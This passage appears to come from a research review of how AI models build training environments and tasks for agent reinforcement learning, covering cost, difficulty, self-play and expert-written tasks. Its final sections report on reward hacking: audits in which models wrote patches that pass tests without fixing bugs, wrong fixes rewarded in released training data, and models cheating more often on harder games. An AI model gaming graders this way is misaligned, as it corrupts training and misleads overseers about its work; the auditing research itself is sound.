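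Zhang and colleagues have released their builder and its training records. A developer that lost access to frontier models could start from these instead of training a builder from scratch.

A small builder is also cheap enough to run at large scale. The Qwen team started with 33.3 million pull requests from the past five years and filtered them down to about a million. The builder succeeded on 75.9% of these, which gave 717,122 environments. Another 90,571 came from pull requests with no linked bug report, where the pipeline used the title and description as the instruction. The total of 807,693 is about 38 times the size of SWE-rebench. At this volume, a developer might reasonably choose the small builder even if Opus had scored a few points higher.

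### How much the procedure contributes

The reverse experiment keeps the model fixed and changes the procedure. *EnvAgent* (2026) divides the building work among several agents, which study the repository, plan what to install and use error messages to repair the container recipe. Across four matched choices of model, it built environments for an average of 43.5 of the benchmark's 54 repositories, compared with 23.5 for the general coding tools Codex and Claude Code. Changing the procedure alone made a difference of 37 percentage points, more than the 29 points between Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder in the Qwen team's test, though the comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ.

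A good procedure can be especially useful to a weak model. *EnvPilot* (2026) tested an installation agent on two models and reports that the agent beat older ones even when running on the small GPT-4o-mini. With that model, EnvPilot used 214,000 tokens, while one of the older agents used 643,000. The paper credits a component that helps the model when it can't resolve conflicts in the environment by itself.

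A developer can also use a strong model sparingly. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes a pipeline in which GPT-5.6 Sol builds only the first environment for each repository. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, then build the rest, using that first success as an example. The pipeline produced environments for 1,170 of the 1,349 repositories it tried. Success rates for the two tiers can't be compared fairly, because the stronger model had no example to follow. If the strong model stopped helping, the developer would still have every recipe the model had already written and would need a new builder only for new repositories.

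Training and procedure can therefore replace much of a builder's general ability when the job is setting up existing code. They suit this job because thousands of repositories fail to install for similar reasons, and the builder can run the tests to check whether a repair worked.

### Inventing applications

A builder that invents a world has no existing tests to rely on. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent World Model, a pipeline that invents database-backed applications, such as online shops and travel services, with almost no human input beyond a list of 100 popular website names.

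The pipeline works in the order a software team might. A model uses the names to generate 1,000 applications, then writes ten tasks that a user might want to do in each. It designs a database that can support these tasks and fills it with sample records. It then specifies the tools an agent will use, such as one for placing an order, and writes the Python code behind them. Finally, it writes code for each task that compares the database before and after an attempt, and another model scores the attempt using this comparison and the record of the attempt. If a piece of code fails to run, the pipeline returns the error message to the model, which gets up to five tries to fix it.

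Building 100 environments with GPT-5 cost $57.09, or about 57 cents each. Specifying the tools was the largest expense, at $23.74. An average environment has about 18 database tables, 35 tools and 2,000 lines of code. Laboratories have paid about $20,000 for a copy of a website. Those copies reproduce a real product's screens, though, while an agent in Agent World Model only calls tools.

Wang and colleagues then had three models build 100 environments each: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.5-122B, an open model.

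| Measure | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databases that worked | 88.3% | 100% | 79% |
| Sample data that worked | 88.2% | 100% | 97% |
| Application code that worked | 86.8% | 99% | 77% |
| Task feasibility (1–5) | 3.99 | 3.84 | 3.15 |
| Fit between data and tasks (1–5) | 4.84 | 4.92 | 4.32 |
| Completeness of tools (1–5) | 4.98 | 4.97 | 4.30 |
| Environments with a bug | 83% | 89% | 100% |
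| Bugs per environment | 2.70 | 2.11 | 3.82 |
| Variety | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The first three rows give the share of components that ran successfully. The scores out of five come from a model that judged whether an agent could do the tasks, whether the sample records supported them, and whether the tools covered what they required. Variety is the average distance between environments when software converts their content into numbers, so a higher figure means the environments are less alike.

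Qwen3.5 was usable but clearly worse. If failures at the three stages are independent, about 59% of its environments would pass all three, compared with 68% for GPT-5 and 99% for Claude. A developer can make up for the lower rate with more attempts, which cost well under a dollar each. Bugs are harder to deal with because they remain in environments that run. Every Qwen3.5 environment had at least one bug, and its tasks scored much lower for feasibility. Its environments were just as varied as the others, which supports Wang and colleagues' view that variety comes from the pipeline, not the model.

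The choice of judge makes these differences less certain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently judged its own environments along with the other models', since GPT-5's scores here are identical to those Claude gave it in a separate comparison. When GPT-5.1 judged the GPT-5 environments, it counted 4.13 bugs per environment, compared with Claude's 2.70, and scored the tools at 3.65, compared with Claude's 4.98. Changing the judge affected both measures more than changing the builder from GPT-5 to Qwen3.5 did.

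Many of the bugs are ordinary programming mistakes. People who inspected the environments attributed 44% of the bugs to unusual inputs the code didn't handle, and 14% to operations that broke the database's rules. More testing would probably catch many of these. Wang and colleagues accepted error rates of up to 10% at each stage to save money, and expect that a stricter limit or a modern coding agent would produce better environments. A weaker builder with a larger testing budget might therefore close part of the gap, but they didn't try this.

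### Inventing three-dimensional worlds

The gap between models was wider in an experiment with 3D scenes. *SimWorld Studio* (2026) has a coding agent build streets and villages in the video-game engine Unreal Engine 5 so that other agents can learn to navigate them. It tested four models in the same agent software, with the same tools and checks. On scenes built from a written description, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 out of 1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.70, and two open Qwen3.5 models with 27 billion and 9 billion parameters scored 0.59 and 0.36.

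The total combines software measurements with a vision model's assessment of the result. In these scenes, the 27-billion-parameter model matched Opus on collisions and on whether objects had proper support, both of which the software checks whenever the builder adds or moves something. It scored lower on how well the scene matched the description, at 0.43 to Opus's 0.63. This suggests that automatic checks can bring a weaker builder up to a stronger one's level on whatever they measure, while the stronger model keeps its advantage on everything else. The test used only nine scenes, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

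SimWorld Studio also measured what each part of the procedure contributes. A coding agent alone scored 0.16. Adding tools for placing and arranging objects raised the score to 0.45, and adding a loop of checking and revising raised it to 0.55. Finally, the agent was allowed to build a library of reusable instructions, writing new ones when it kept making the same kind of mistake, and the score reached 0.76. In one case, a maze had too many obstacles to get through, so the agent wrote a general procedure for clearing blocked layouts.

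The procedure therefore added 0.60, about three times the gap between Opus and the 27-billion-parameter model. But the smallest model, with the same tools and feedback, still scored less than half as much as Opus. A builder seems to need a certain amount of ability before it can use them well. Written guidance doesn't always help either. *AgentMercury* (2026) asked models to create simulated businesses from short briefs and found that adding an explicit building recipe did not consistently improve the results.

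People can also make up for some of what a model lacks. In *AutoEnv*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 throughout to build small text-based games, at an average cost of $4.12 each, and varied how much people helped. Language models wrote 100 game ideas. For 25 of them, a person pointed out vague or contradictory rules and had a model rewrite the idea before any coding began. Of those 25 games, 80% passed every automatic check, compared with 60% of the 75 that nobody had reviewed. With so few games, the gap could be partly luck. The reviewed games also cost less to build, at $3.48 against $4.33, not counting the reviewer's time.

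### What a better builder would be worth

None of these experiments compared how much agents improved after training on environments from different builders. Wang and colleagues, for instance, compared three builders but trained agents only on the environments GPT-5 made.

Two other teams compared trained agents, although their builders only wrote tasks and conversations for existing tools. *RODS* (2026) replaced Qwen3-32B with GLM-4.5-Air as the task writer, and the trained agent's score fell by 0.75 points. Removing a step that rewrites tasks to make them coherent lowered the score by 5.13 points. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) replaced Gemma-4-31B with Qwen3-32B and describes the score differences as noise, although one of its two trained agents lost 6.4 points on one test. All three writers were mid-sized models, and the agents they trained were much smaller. The results suggest that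 a developer can swap one mid-sized writer for another, but they don't show that a mid-sized writer is as good as a frontier one.

A larger difference in ability had a much larger effect in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026), which used models to generate training examples for proving that programs are correct. A model trained on examples from Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 49% of the test problems when it could debug its proofs. The same model trained on examples from the lightweight o4-mini solved 22%. But this model learned by imitating the examples, so any weakness in them directly affected its training. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from its own attempts, so a weak builder's poor problem-solving does less direct harm, but its mistakes in the grader do more.

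*Ask to Distill* (2026) reported a result for programming questions that was closer to the Qwen team's. A weaker model trained with reinforcement learning to write such questions produced more useful ones than a strong model with no special training. These are single questions with no environment, so they are simpler than anything a builder of agent tasks has to make.

Quality checks also affect what agents learn. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), which generates tasks for agents that use a computer screen, removed its five checks one at a time and trained a small model on each resulting set. Each removal lowered the average score by 2.6 to 9.3 points. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) builds tasks in which an agent writes a whole repository. A feedback loop that revised the environments during construction added 5.1 points to the trained agent's score on a test of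 that skill.

### A working build can still be a bad task

Builders' success rates leave out flaws that matter a great deal in training. Chen and colleagues found that some of their finished tasks had vague instructions, some had containers that didn't match the stated requirements, and some had tests that didn't fit the task and could reject correct work or accept wrong work. Tasks with any of these flaws can pass a check that only compares the faulty and fixed versions. To find the flaws, the team built another agent to judge quality, which was right on 78.7% of a set of human-labelled examples. The small builder tied with Opus 4.5 on working builds, but Opus may still have written clearer tasks or better tests, and nobody measured this.

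Difficulty is just as hard to judge from these experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 62.6% of the tasks that GPT-5 built in Agent World Model, and GPT-5.1 solved 36.1%. Of the tasks that needed the most tool calls, 69% were solved by neither model. But the judges also found that bugs blocked 11.5% to 14% of the tasks in a sample of these environments, so bugs rather than difficulty probably caused some of the failures. There are no equivalent figures for the tasks that Qwen3.5 built. If more of them went unsolved, that could be because more of them were broken.

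One game in *AutoEnv* shows how a grader can look sound until a strong agent plays the game. The player tries to profit by trading goods between three currencies, and GPT-5 scored 138.84% of the estimated maximum. The grader rewarded every gain but never subtracted losses, so a player could score more by repeatedly winning and losing money than by ending up richer. Zhang and colleagues attribute GPT-5's score to a cautious estimate of the maximum, not a bug, but an agent trained on the game would learn to trade constantly whether or not it made money. The game had passed every check, including one in which two models played it to make sure the weaker one didn't consistently win. Those two models scored only 13% and 22%, and Claude Sonnet 4, which had built the game, scored 18%.

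## Whether generated tasks are hard enough to train the best models

A generated task is useful to a frontier developer only if the developer's own model sometimes fails it and training on it makes the model better at other work. Most studies of generated tasks measure the improvement on other work, using a fairly small model, while DeepSeek measured both the failures and the improvement.

### Tasks that defeat their builder

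*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on the model of that name, describes about 85,000 agent tasks. Most use real tools: 50,275 involve searching the web, 24,667 are the GitHub coding tasks that Kourabi and Patel counted, and 5,908 are reasoning problems that the agent solves by running code. A model made both the other 4,417 tasks and their 1,827 environments.

The building agent receives a category, such as planning a trip, and a sandbox with a command line and a search tool. It collects data from the internet, stores it in a database and writes tools for reading it, such as one that lists a city's hotels. It then writes a simple task and two Python functions, one to solve the task and one to check an answer. The solving function can call the tools and do calculations but can't read the database directly, so it has no more access than the agent in training will have. If the checker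 rejects the solution, the building agent revises either function until they agree. It then makes the task harder in stages, updating both functions each time and adding tools if the existing ones aren't enough.

In one example, a traveller wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total, both restaurants need at least four stars, and the attraction ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. The rules are looser if the hotel is cheaper. Finding a valid itinerary means searching through many combinations, although checking one takes a few comparisons.

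DeepSeek then trained V3.2 on the tasks and kept only those the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. This filter needs no outside model. It removes impossible tasks along with some very hard ones, since a model with a true pass rate of 1% on a task has a 37% chance of failing all 100 attempts. But it doesn't prove that the checkers are right. The builder can resolve a mismatch between the two functions by loosening the checker, and the functions can match even when both implement the instruction incorrectly.

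To find out how hard the tasks were, DeepSeek gave a random 50 to V3.2-Exp, the earlier model that had built them, and to three closed models then among the best available.

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in two | Solved at least once in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (the builder) | 12% | 18% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 47% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51% | 65% | 74% |
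| GPT-5 | 62% | 75% | 82% |

The builder could rarely do its own tasks. The stronger models did much better, but even GPT-5 failed 38% of the time.

These scores also give a rough idea of which model could have learned more from the tasks, since a task produces a training signal only if a model passes some attempts and fails others. GPT-5 passed both of two attempts on about 49% of tasks (twice 62%, minus 75%), so it can't have passed all four on more than that. It passed at least one of four on 82%, so its results must have been mixed on at least 33%. For V3.2-Exp the mixed share can't be higher than 26%, because it failed all four attempts on the rest. With only 50 tasks, each share could be off by more than ten points, so the order of the two models is uncertain. Still, a weaker model had made tasks that would have been useful for training a much stronger one, provided that their checkers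 were sound.

DeepSeek also trained on these tasks alone, starting from a version of V3.2 that had learned only by imitating examples. It switched off extended reasoning to make the effect of the tasks easier to see. The model improved substantially on τ²-bench, which tests customer service, and on MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, which test the use of outside software tools. V3.2-Exp, whose reinforcement learning had covered only code and search, showed no such improvement. DeepSeek published this comparison as a graph without figures, so the exact gains aren't available. The comparison is still good evidence that invented tasks can teach skills that real coding tasks don't.

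The finished V3.2 trained on all the groups, and DeepSeek's own models did most of the work of building them. They set up the code repositories and wrote the search questions, keeping only those that several versions of DeepSeek's models had all answered wrongly. V3.2 matched GPT-5 on τ²-bench (80.3% to 80.2%), came close on MCP-Universe (45.9% to 47.9%), and was well behind on MCP-Mark (38.0% to 50.9%). So a developer can get near the frontier with environments that its own models built. But DeepSeek's builder was about as capable as the learner was at the start. A frontier developer whose model refused to help would face a bigger gap between builder and learner.

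### Fitting the task to the learner

DeepSeek's builder made tasks harder without knowing how the learner would do on them. The method in *Envs-FORGE*, by contrast, uses the learner's pass rate to decide whether to make an existing task harder, easier or merely different. Each of these changes can stay with the same skill or move to a neighbouring one, which gives six options. The method assumes that a harder version will lower the pass rate by 25 percentage points and an easier one will raise it by 25, with shifts about two-thirds as large when the skill changes. It then scores each option by its predicted pass rate p:

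F = exp(−(p − 0.5)² / (2 × 0.2²))

The score is highest at a predicted pass rate of 50%. An optimisation program selects an option, and a model rewrites the instruction, data, reference solution, tests and container together. The task enters training only if its reference solution passes its tests.

One original task, which the learner never solved, was to set up a live logging service and monitor it. The new version kept the log analysis but replaced the service with fixed files. Another task, which the learner always solved, was to merge three files of contact details. Its new version added rules about missing values, quotation marks and the order of rows. Those additions will probably make the learner fail more often, but they look like what Bercovich calls clerical difficulty.

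The experiment compared this method with three fixed methods: writing a close variant of each task (few-shot), inventing a related task (Self-Instruct), and always deepening or broadening the original (Evol-Instruct). Each of the four methods produced 100 tasks for training Qwen 3.5 35B, a mid-sized open model, with reinforcement learning.

| Training tasks | Terminal-Bench core | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
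|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 23.0% | 73.4% |
| Few-shot | 43.2% | 24.1% | 74.6% |
| Self-Instruct | 45.6% | 27.3% | 75.2% |
| Evol-Instruct | 46.8% | 25.6% | 75.8% |
| Envs-FORGE | 49.2% | 29.4% | 77.1% |

The best fixed recipe on each test achieved about two-thirds to three-quarters of the gain. Choosing the change to suit the learner added another 1.3 to 2.4 points, a small margin for what appears to be one training run per method. The study also lacked a run of the same pipeline with the selector switched off, so other differences between the methods may have contributed. The improvement over no added training was somewhat larger for bigger learners, rising from 6.8 points for a 4-billion-parameter model to 9.2 for the 35-billion-parameter one. That is mildly encouraging for using the method on frontier models, which are vastly larger.

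### Builders that train with the agent

A builder can also learn from the agent's results. *GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model to write tasks and another to solve them. The builder earned the most reward when the agent solved half of a batch. At first the agent solved 13.8% of the builder's tasks, but its success rate soon settled between roughly 40% and 60%, even as the solutions grew longer. Its average score on five outside tests rose from 33.0 to 53.6. The largest gain was on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, where its score rose from 14.2 to 54.5.

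Guo and colleagues then compared their small builder with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far stronger model that wrote its training data in advance. On a test of calling software functions, the agent scored 0.458 with the small builder and 0.438 with Gemini's data, although Gemini's data was about 3.3 times the size of the original training set. Feedback from the agent seems to have helped more here than the builder's ability. But Gemini didn't get the same feedback, so the experiment doesn't show that a weak builder is as good as a strong one that can also adapt. The tasks were also much simpler than a modern agent's work. Guo and colleagues split ALFWorld's long tasks into single steps for testing, and their grader compared each answer with an expected one.

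Wei and colleagues applied self-play to real software by having one 32-billion-parameter model, Meta's Code World Model, alternate between planting bugs and repairing them. When planting bugs, the model earned −1 for a bug that failed the automatic checks and −0.8 for a valid bug that it always or never managed to fix. For other bugs the reward was 1 − 1.8s, where s is the share of repair attempts that succeeded, so a bug fixed in one of eight attempts earned 0.775 and one fixed in four of eight earned only 0.1. The model's failed repairs also became new bugs, because a half-finished repair resembles the tangled faults that programmers often create by accident.

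Self-play training raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it scored higher than a version trained in the same repositories on human-written issues and tests. When solving tasks in self-play, the model was given only tests that specified the right behaviour, yet it improved on benchmarks made up of written bug reports.

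Self-play worked better than training the solver on a stock of bugs from earlier self-play runs. This could be because a changing builder supplies more suitable bugs, or because planting bugs is itself good practice, since the model has to work out how a repository and its tests function. Dropping the solver's success rate from the builder's reward made almost no difference, but Wei and colleagues' builder still learned which bugs passed the checks, and it shared its weights with a solver that was improving. This may explain the apparent conflict with GenEnv, in which a builder that learned to aim for 50% success did 12.3% better than an untrained one. Both results are compatible with the idea that a builder needs to keep up with its agent, which would count against using a much weaker builder.

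Self-play also gives a developer a builder exactly as capable as its agent, without needing help from a finished model. If the model sometimes declined to plant a bug, it would receive a reward of −1 for those attempts, and training would make refusal less common. Nobody has published a test of this on a frontier model.

### Tasks written by experts

For comparison, *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of customer support at Corecraft, a fictional seller of computer parts. The simulation is from Surge AI, a company that supplies human-made training data, and has more than 2,500 records of customers, orders, warranties and so on, with 23 tools for working with them.

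People did most of the work that determines what the agent learns. Domain experts designed the tasks and rubrics, and annotators filled the company with consistent records. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, a companion study, reports that experts also read the agents' attempts and sorted their failures. A language model grades each final answer against the experts' rubric.

Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum effort, scored 30.8%, the best result by a frontier model of early 2026. GPT-5.2 scored 29.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 27.2%. These scores are low partly because an answer passes only if it meets every criterion. An agent that met each of ten independent criteria 90% of the time would pass only 35% of tasks. The low scores therefore don't show that experts' tasks are harder than DeepSeek's synthetic ones, which used a different kind of grader.

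In one instructive failure, GPT-5.2 had to find every November order for a product. The search tool returned ten results, the most it could return at once, and the oldest was from 18 November. GPT-5.2 treated the list as complete and never asked for the rest. A weak model could easily add a limit like that with one line of code. It is harder to know that a strong agent will miss the limit and that the mistake matters in real work, although a weak model could find out by running the agent.

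Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, a large open model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 of the tasks, going through each task once. They rewarded it for the share of criteria it met, so an attempt could earn partial credit without passing.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen Corecraft tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| Calling several functions at once (BFCL Parallel) | 91.0% | 95.5% |
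| Retail customer service (τ²-Bench Retail) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Long tasks in varied software (Toolathlon) | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The Toolathlon gain is the most impressive, because its 108 tasks include managing servers and marking students' assignments, which have little to do with selling computer parts. The share of tasks the model solved in all three runs nearly doubled, from 9.3% to 17.6%. The model was also closer to the frontier than the models trained in most of this research. Before training, it did about as well on the unseen Corecraft tasks as GPT-5.2, which scored 24.8%, and afterwards it matched GPT-5.1's 36.9%.

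This shows that a fairly small set of expert tasks can teach a capable model skills that carry over to other work. It doesn't show that the experts were necessary, because Mehta and colleagues didn't train the same model on generated tasks, a comparison they list as future work. DeepSeek's synthetic tasks also improved results on τ²-bench, so skills learned from synthetic tasks can carry over too.

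### Real code with generated parts

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) made an early comparison of human and generated material. It collected real code changes from GitHub and had a model write a bug report for each, using the change and the tests that it fixed. If a change had no suitable tests, the pipeline generated those too. Models that learned from 400 attempts at the generated problems solved 27.8% of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and models that learned from 400 attempts at real GitHub issues solved 28.0%, a difference of one bug.

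The result supports a narrower claim than it appears to, because people had written the underlying code in both cases and only the description and some of the tests were synthetic. The learners also imitated successful attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so neither set contained a task Sonnet couldn't solve. The comparison therefore couldn't show whether real issues include more very hard problems than synthetic ones.

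In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) put more effort into selecting tasks. They used DeepSeek-V3.2, by then no longer a leading model, to turn 572,114 pull requests into 45,320 working Python environments called OpenSWE. The work took about two weeks on 64 machines and cost $891,000, or about $20 per environment.

Many of the environments ran but were poor training material. In one, the issue asked for a check of a full commit identifier, but the tests accepted only its first seven characters, so solutions that followed the instruction failed. Another issue made its task too easy by naming both the file and the text to change. To remove such cases, Fu and colleagues had GLM-4.7 attempt every task four times and kept the successful attempts from tasks it had solved once or twice. This cost another $576,000 and left about 13,000 attempts from roughly 9,000 environments. The whole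 project therefore cost about $163 for each environment kept, less than the $200 to $2,000 that Barber and Denain's interviewees gave as the typical price of a task.

Fu and colleagues trained two open models to imitate these attempts, using a standard agent program called SWE-Agent. For comparison, they trained the same models on SWE-rebench, the older collection of mined tasks.

| Source of training tasks | 32-billion-parameter model | 72-billion-parameter model |
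|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 50.2% | 63.4% |
| OpenSWE | 62.4% | 66.0% |
| Both | 61.4% | 68.0% |

Fu and colleagues attribute OpenSWE's advantage to both its size and the filtering. But they applied the same filter to both sources, so this comparison can't show how much the filtering helped. OpenSWE started with more than twice as many environments, which could account for much of its advantage. That advantage shrank from 12.2 points for the smaller model to 2.6 for the larger one. If it kept shrinking, a frontier model would gain very little from training on OpenSWE instead of the other source, although two model sizes aren't enough to establish a trend.

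Like any solver used as a filter, GLM-4.7 would also have removed sound tasks that were too hard for it. The developer of a stronger agent could recover them by screening again with that agent, which would take more computing.

### How far the gains carry over

Training on OpenSWE also raised the larger model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 60.4% to 72.6%. This is weak evidence that fixing bugs teaches general reasoning, because neither model had previously been trained to follow instructions, and almost any orderly worked examples might have helped them. They may also have picked up some of GLM-4.7's way of reasoning.

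Transfer from simulated software to real software is a more direct test. *Fara-1.5* (2026) trained an agent in copies of four websites, including Apple's and GitHub's, and the agent's performance improved on the live sites. This suggests that an imperfect copy can be close enough to the original to be useful. *CrossEnv* (November 2026) linked several invented services so that an agent had to use information from one to act in another. Training on single services and then on combinations of them gave competitive results on four outside benchmarks, with fewer examples than rival methods. There was also some evidence that the training transferred to new combinations and longer workflows.

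These results make it unlikely that generated tasks teach only the quirks of their own environments. They provide less evidence about whether such tasks can improve a model that already does well on the outside tests.

### The missing experiment at the frontier

Most of the models trained in this research had between 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Those above that range, V3.2 and GLM 4.6, were strong open models but not the best models overall. Tasks that improve a small model may be ones a frontier model solves every time.

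Training by imitation makes the results harder to interpret. In *Skill2Env*, for example, the open model Kimi-K3 built 2,963 tasks and made them harder whenever a 35-billion-parameter model scored above 0.7 out of 1. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then attempted the tasks, and the 35-billion-parameter model was trained on 1,500 of the best attempts. Its average score on seven benchmarks rose from 36.6 to 45.0. Both the tasks and a good teacher contributed to that gain, but the result doesn't show how much each contributed. A frontier developer has no better model to imitate, so its agent must find solutions by itself, and it will also find faults in the graders that a well-behaved teacher never exploited.

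The benchmarks are also out of date. Leading closed models already scored 75% to 77% on SWE-bench Verified in December 2025, and newer models have largely solved it. A learner that improves from 50% to 62% is acquiring skills that frontier models already have.

No public study has trained a leading model only on environments from a clearly weaker builder. Such a study would start with a frontier model that hadn't yet been through reinforcement learning on agent tasks. One copy would train on tasks from a builder three to six months behind the frontier, another on tasks from a frontier builder, and a third on tasks from skilled people. Each copy would get the same number of tasks and the same amount of computing, and the learner could screen all three sets for difficulty. The frontier model would have to be kept from writing solutions, judging attempts or repairing graders for the weaker builder's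 tasks, because those environments would then no longer be the weaker builder's work alone.

Training would also have to run long enough for tasks to become too easy and for cheating to appear, because a weak builder's tasks might work as well as a strong builder's at first but stop helping sooner. The final tests would need to be new, private and hard for the best models, and people would need to read a sample of the successful attempts to check for cheating.

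At Mechanize's 2025 estimate of $480 in computing per task per run, one training run on 5,000 tasks would cost $2.4 million. Two runs for each of the three builders would cost $14.4 million, excluding the cost of the tasks. A frontier lab could afford that but might have little reason to publish the result.

Outside researchers could run a cheaper version with a recent open-weight model as the agent and one released six months earlier as the builder. This would test whether a builder that lags behind its agent by a realistic amount can still make tasks hard enough to train it, but the result might not hold for the strongest models.

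## How often graders reward wrong work, and who finds the faults

When a grader accepts wrong work, training makes the agent more likely to produce that kind of work again, which is why builders worry about reward hacking. Auditors have measured how often public graders make this mistake, including graders that people had already checked, and one frontier developer has described the problem in its own training.

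### Running every suspicious patch

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) used a model to attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that human reviewers had screened to remove unclear bug reports and unfair tests. For each task, the model read the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, then wrote up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug.

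An attacker's patch can pass because it actually fixes the bug, so Rajan compared each passing patch with the reference solution, first as text and then by running both. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote scripts that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs to see whether the results matched. A task counted as hackable if at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference.

Claude Sonnet 4, as the attacker, got a patch accepted on 14 tasks. On three of them, the only passing patches were the correct fix, which left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4%. Rajan then repeated the attack with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose figures in the table are averages of three runs.

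| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on a case the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference solution | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tasks and tests were the same in every row, so the rate rose from 22.4% to 57.8% because a better attacker found more of the existing faults. Even Sonnet 5.5 missed some each time: it found 28 or 29 hackable tasks in each of three runs, but 35, or 71%, across all three. A fault rate therefore depends on the attacker's ability, information and number of tries as well as on the task. For a developer training a frontier agent, a rate measured with a weaker attacker is only a minimum.

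The rates can also overstate the harm, since a patch may differ from the reference on some unusual input and still be a reasonable fix. Counting only the patches that a human reader judged to be hacks lowers Sonnet 4's rate to 16.3%. The last row is closer to the situation of an agent in training, because the attacker didn't see the reference solution. In those runs, 31% of the passing patches were correct fixes, which an audit based on the attacker's own account would have counted as cheating.

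Leaderboards are a poor substitute for this kind of attack. Rajan found that, across 134 public submissions, models' pass rate was 28.6 points higher on tasks Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of the same rated difficulty. But most of that gap arose because the hackable tasks were easier to pass, honestly or not.

### Wrong fixes in real training data

Most agents in training are not told to cheat, so they should exploit fewer faults than an attacker does. To see how many faults they exploit, Rajan applied the same check to attempts that developers had already used as training data.

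SWE-smith released 5,016 attempts that had passed their tests and were used to train an open coding model. Rajan ran 873 of them whose patches differed in wording from the reference patch, and 19.4% behaved differently from it on a case the bug report described. Opus 5.5 reviewed the differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. Most of the other differences were harmless, such as results in a different order. A second model, which did not see those verdicts, was stricter. At least one of the two models judged 10.5% of the 873 to be wrong, but no person labelled these cases.

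The same method found wrong fixes in 5.4% of 485 attempts from R2E-Gym and 2.3% of 384 from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. In two of the NVIDIA cases, the tests covered only unrelated work from the same pull request, so the agent received full reward for a patch that didn't address the bug. In 15 of the harmless cases from SWE-smith, by contrast, the agent had followed the model-written bug report more closely than the reference solution did.

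These percentages are averages over many tasks, and a grading fault matters more on a hard task. If an agent honestly solves a task in 2% of attempts and passes wrongly in another 2%, half of what training reinforces is wrong. Agents also seem to cheat more when a task is hard to solve honestly. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted opportunities to cheat in simple text games and automatically recorded whether models took them. Across five models and three games, cheating generally became more common as the games got harder. Forbidding it reduced the rate but never to zero. On a larger set of games, the average cheating rate ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Newer models may behave differently, but a weak grader probably does the most damage on the hard tasks that a frontier developer most wants.

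### Repairs that reject correct work

Finding a fault is easier than fixing it. Rajan had Sonnet 4 write new tests to block the attacks it had found, and ran each test on the reference solution. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the reference solution. Adding those tests to a grader would have penalised correct work. Six of them were examined more closely and had ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong import path or an expected result that was the opposite of what the function's documentation described.

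A model judge was unreliable. It approved 92 tests as blocking the attack they targeted. Running the code could check 61 of those verdicts, and the judge was right about 31. Of the 30 tests it got wrong, 14 rejected the reference solution and 16 accepted both the reference solution and the attack. In one run, the judge reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks had been fixed, but running the code confirmed only one.

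Discarding every test that failed on the reference removed the first kind of error, but execution still confirmed only two repaired tasks. This was partly because a mistake in Rajan's software let a later run overwrite the file of attacks, so most of the new tests targeted attacks other than those execution had confirmed. The first version of the paper had relied on the judge and reported 9 of 11 tasks repaired.

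Later repairs were much more successful. Rajan eventually confirmed 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith's data and, for 290 of them (90%), produced a test that the reference passes and the wrong fix fails. All nine wrong fixes in NVIDIA's data also have such a test.

The 90% and the 61.9% aren't directly comparable. The 90% is the share of wrong fixes for which at least one good test survived, however many bad ones the pipeline discarded, while the 61.9% is the share of individual tests that were bad. A different model may also have written the later tests. Rajan names Sonnet 4 for the early tests but doesn't name the model for the later ones, and by then was using Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 for other steps. A stronger model could explain part of the improvement. Running the later tests showed that each one catches its wrong fix and accepts the reference solution, but not that it accepts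 every other correct solution.

### Terminal Wrench and its changing count

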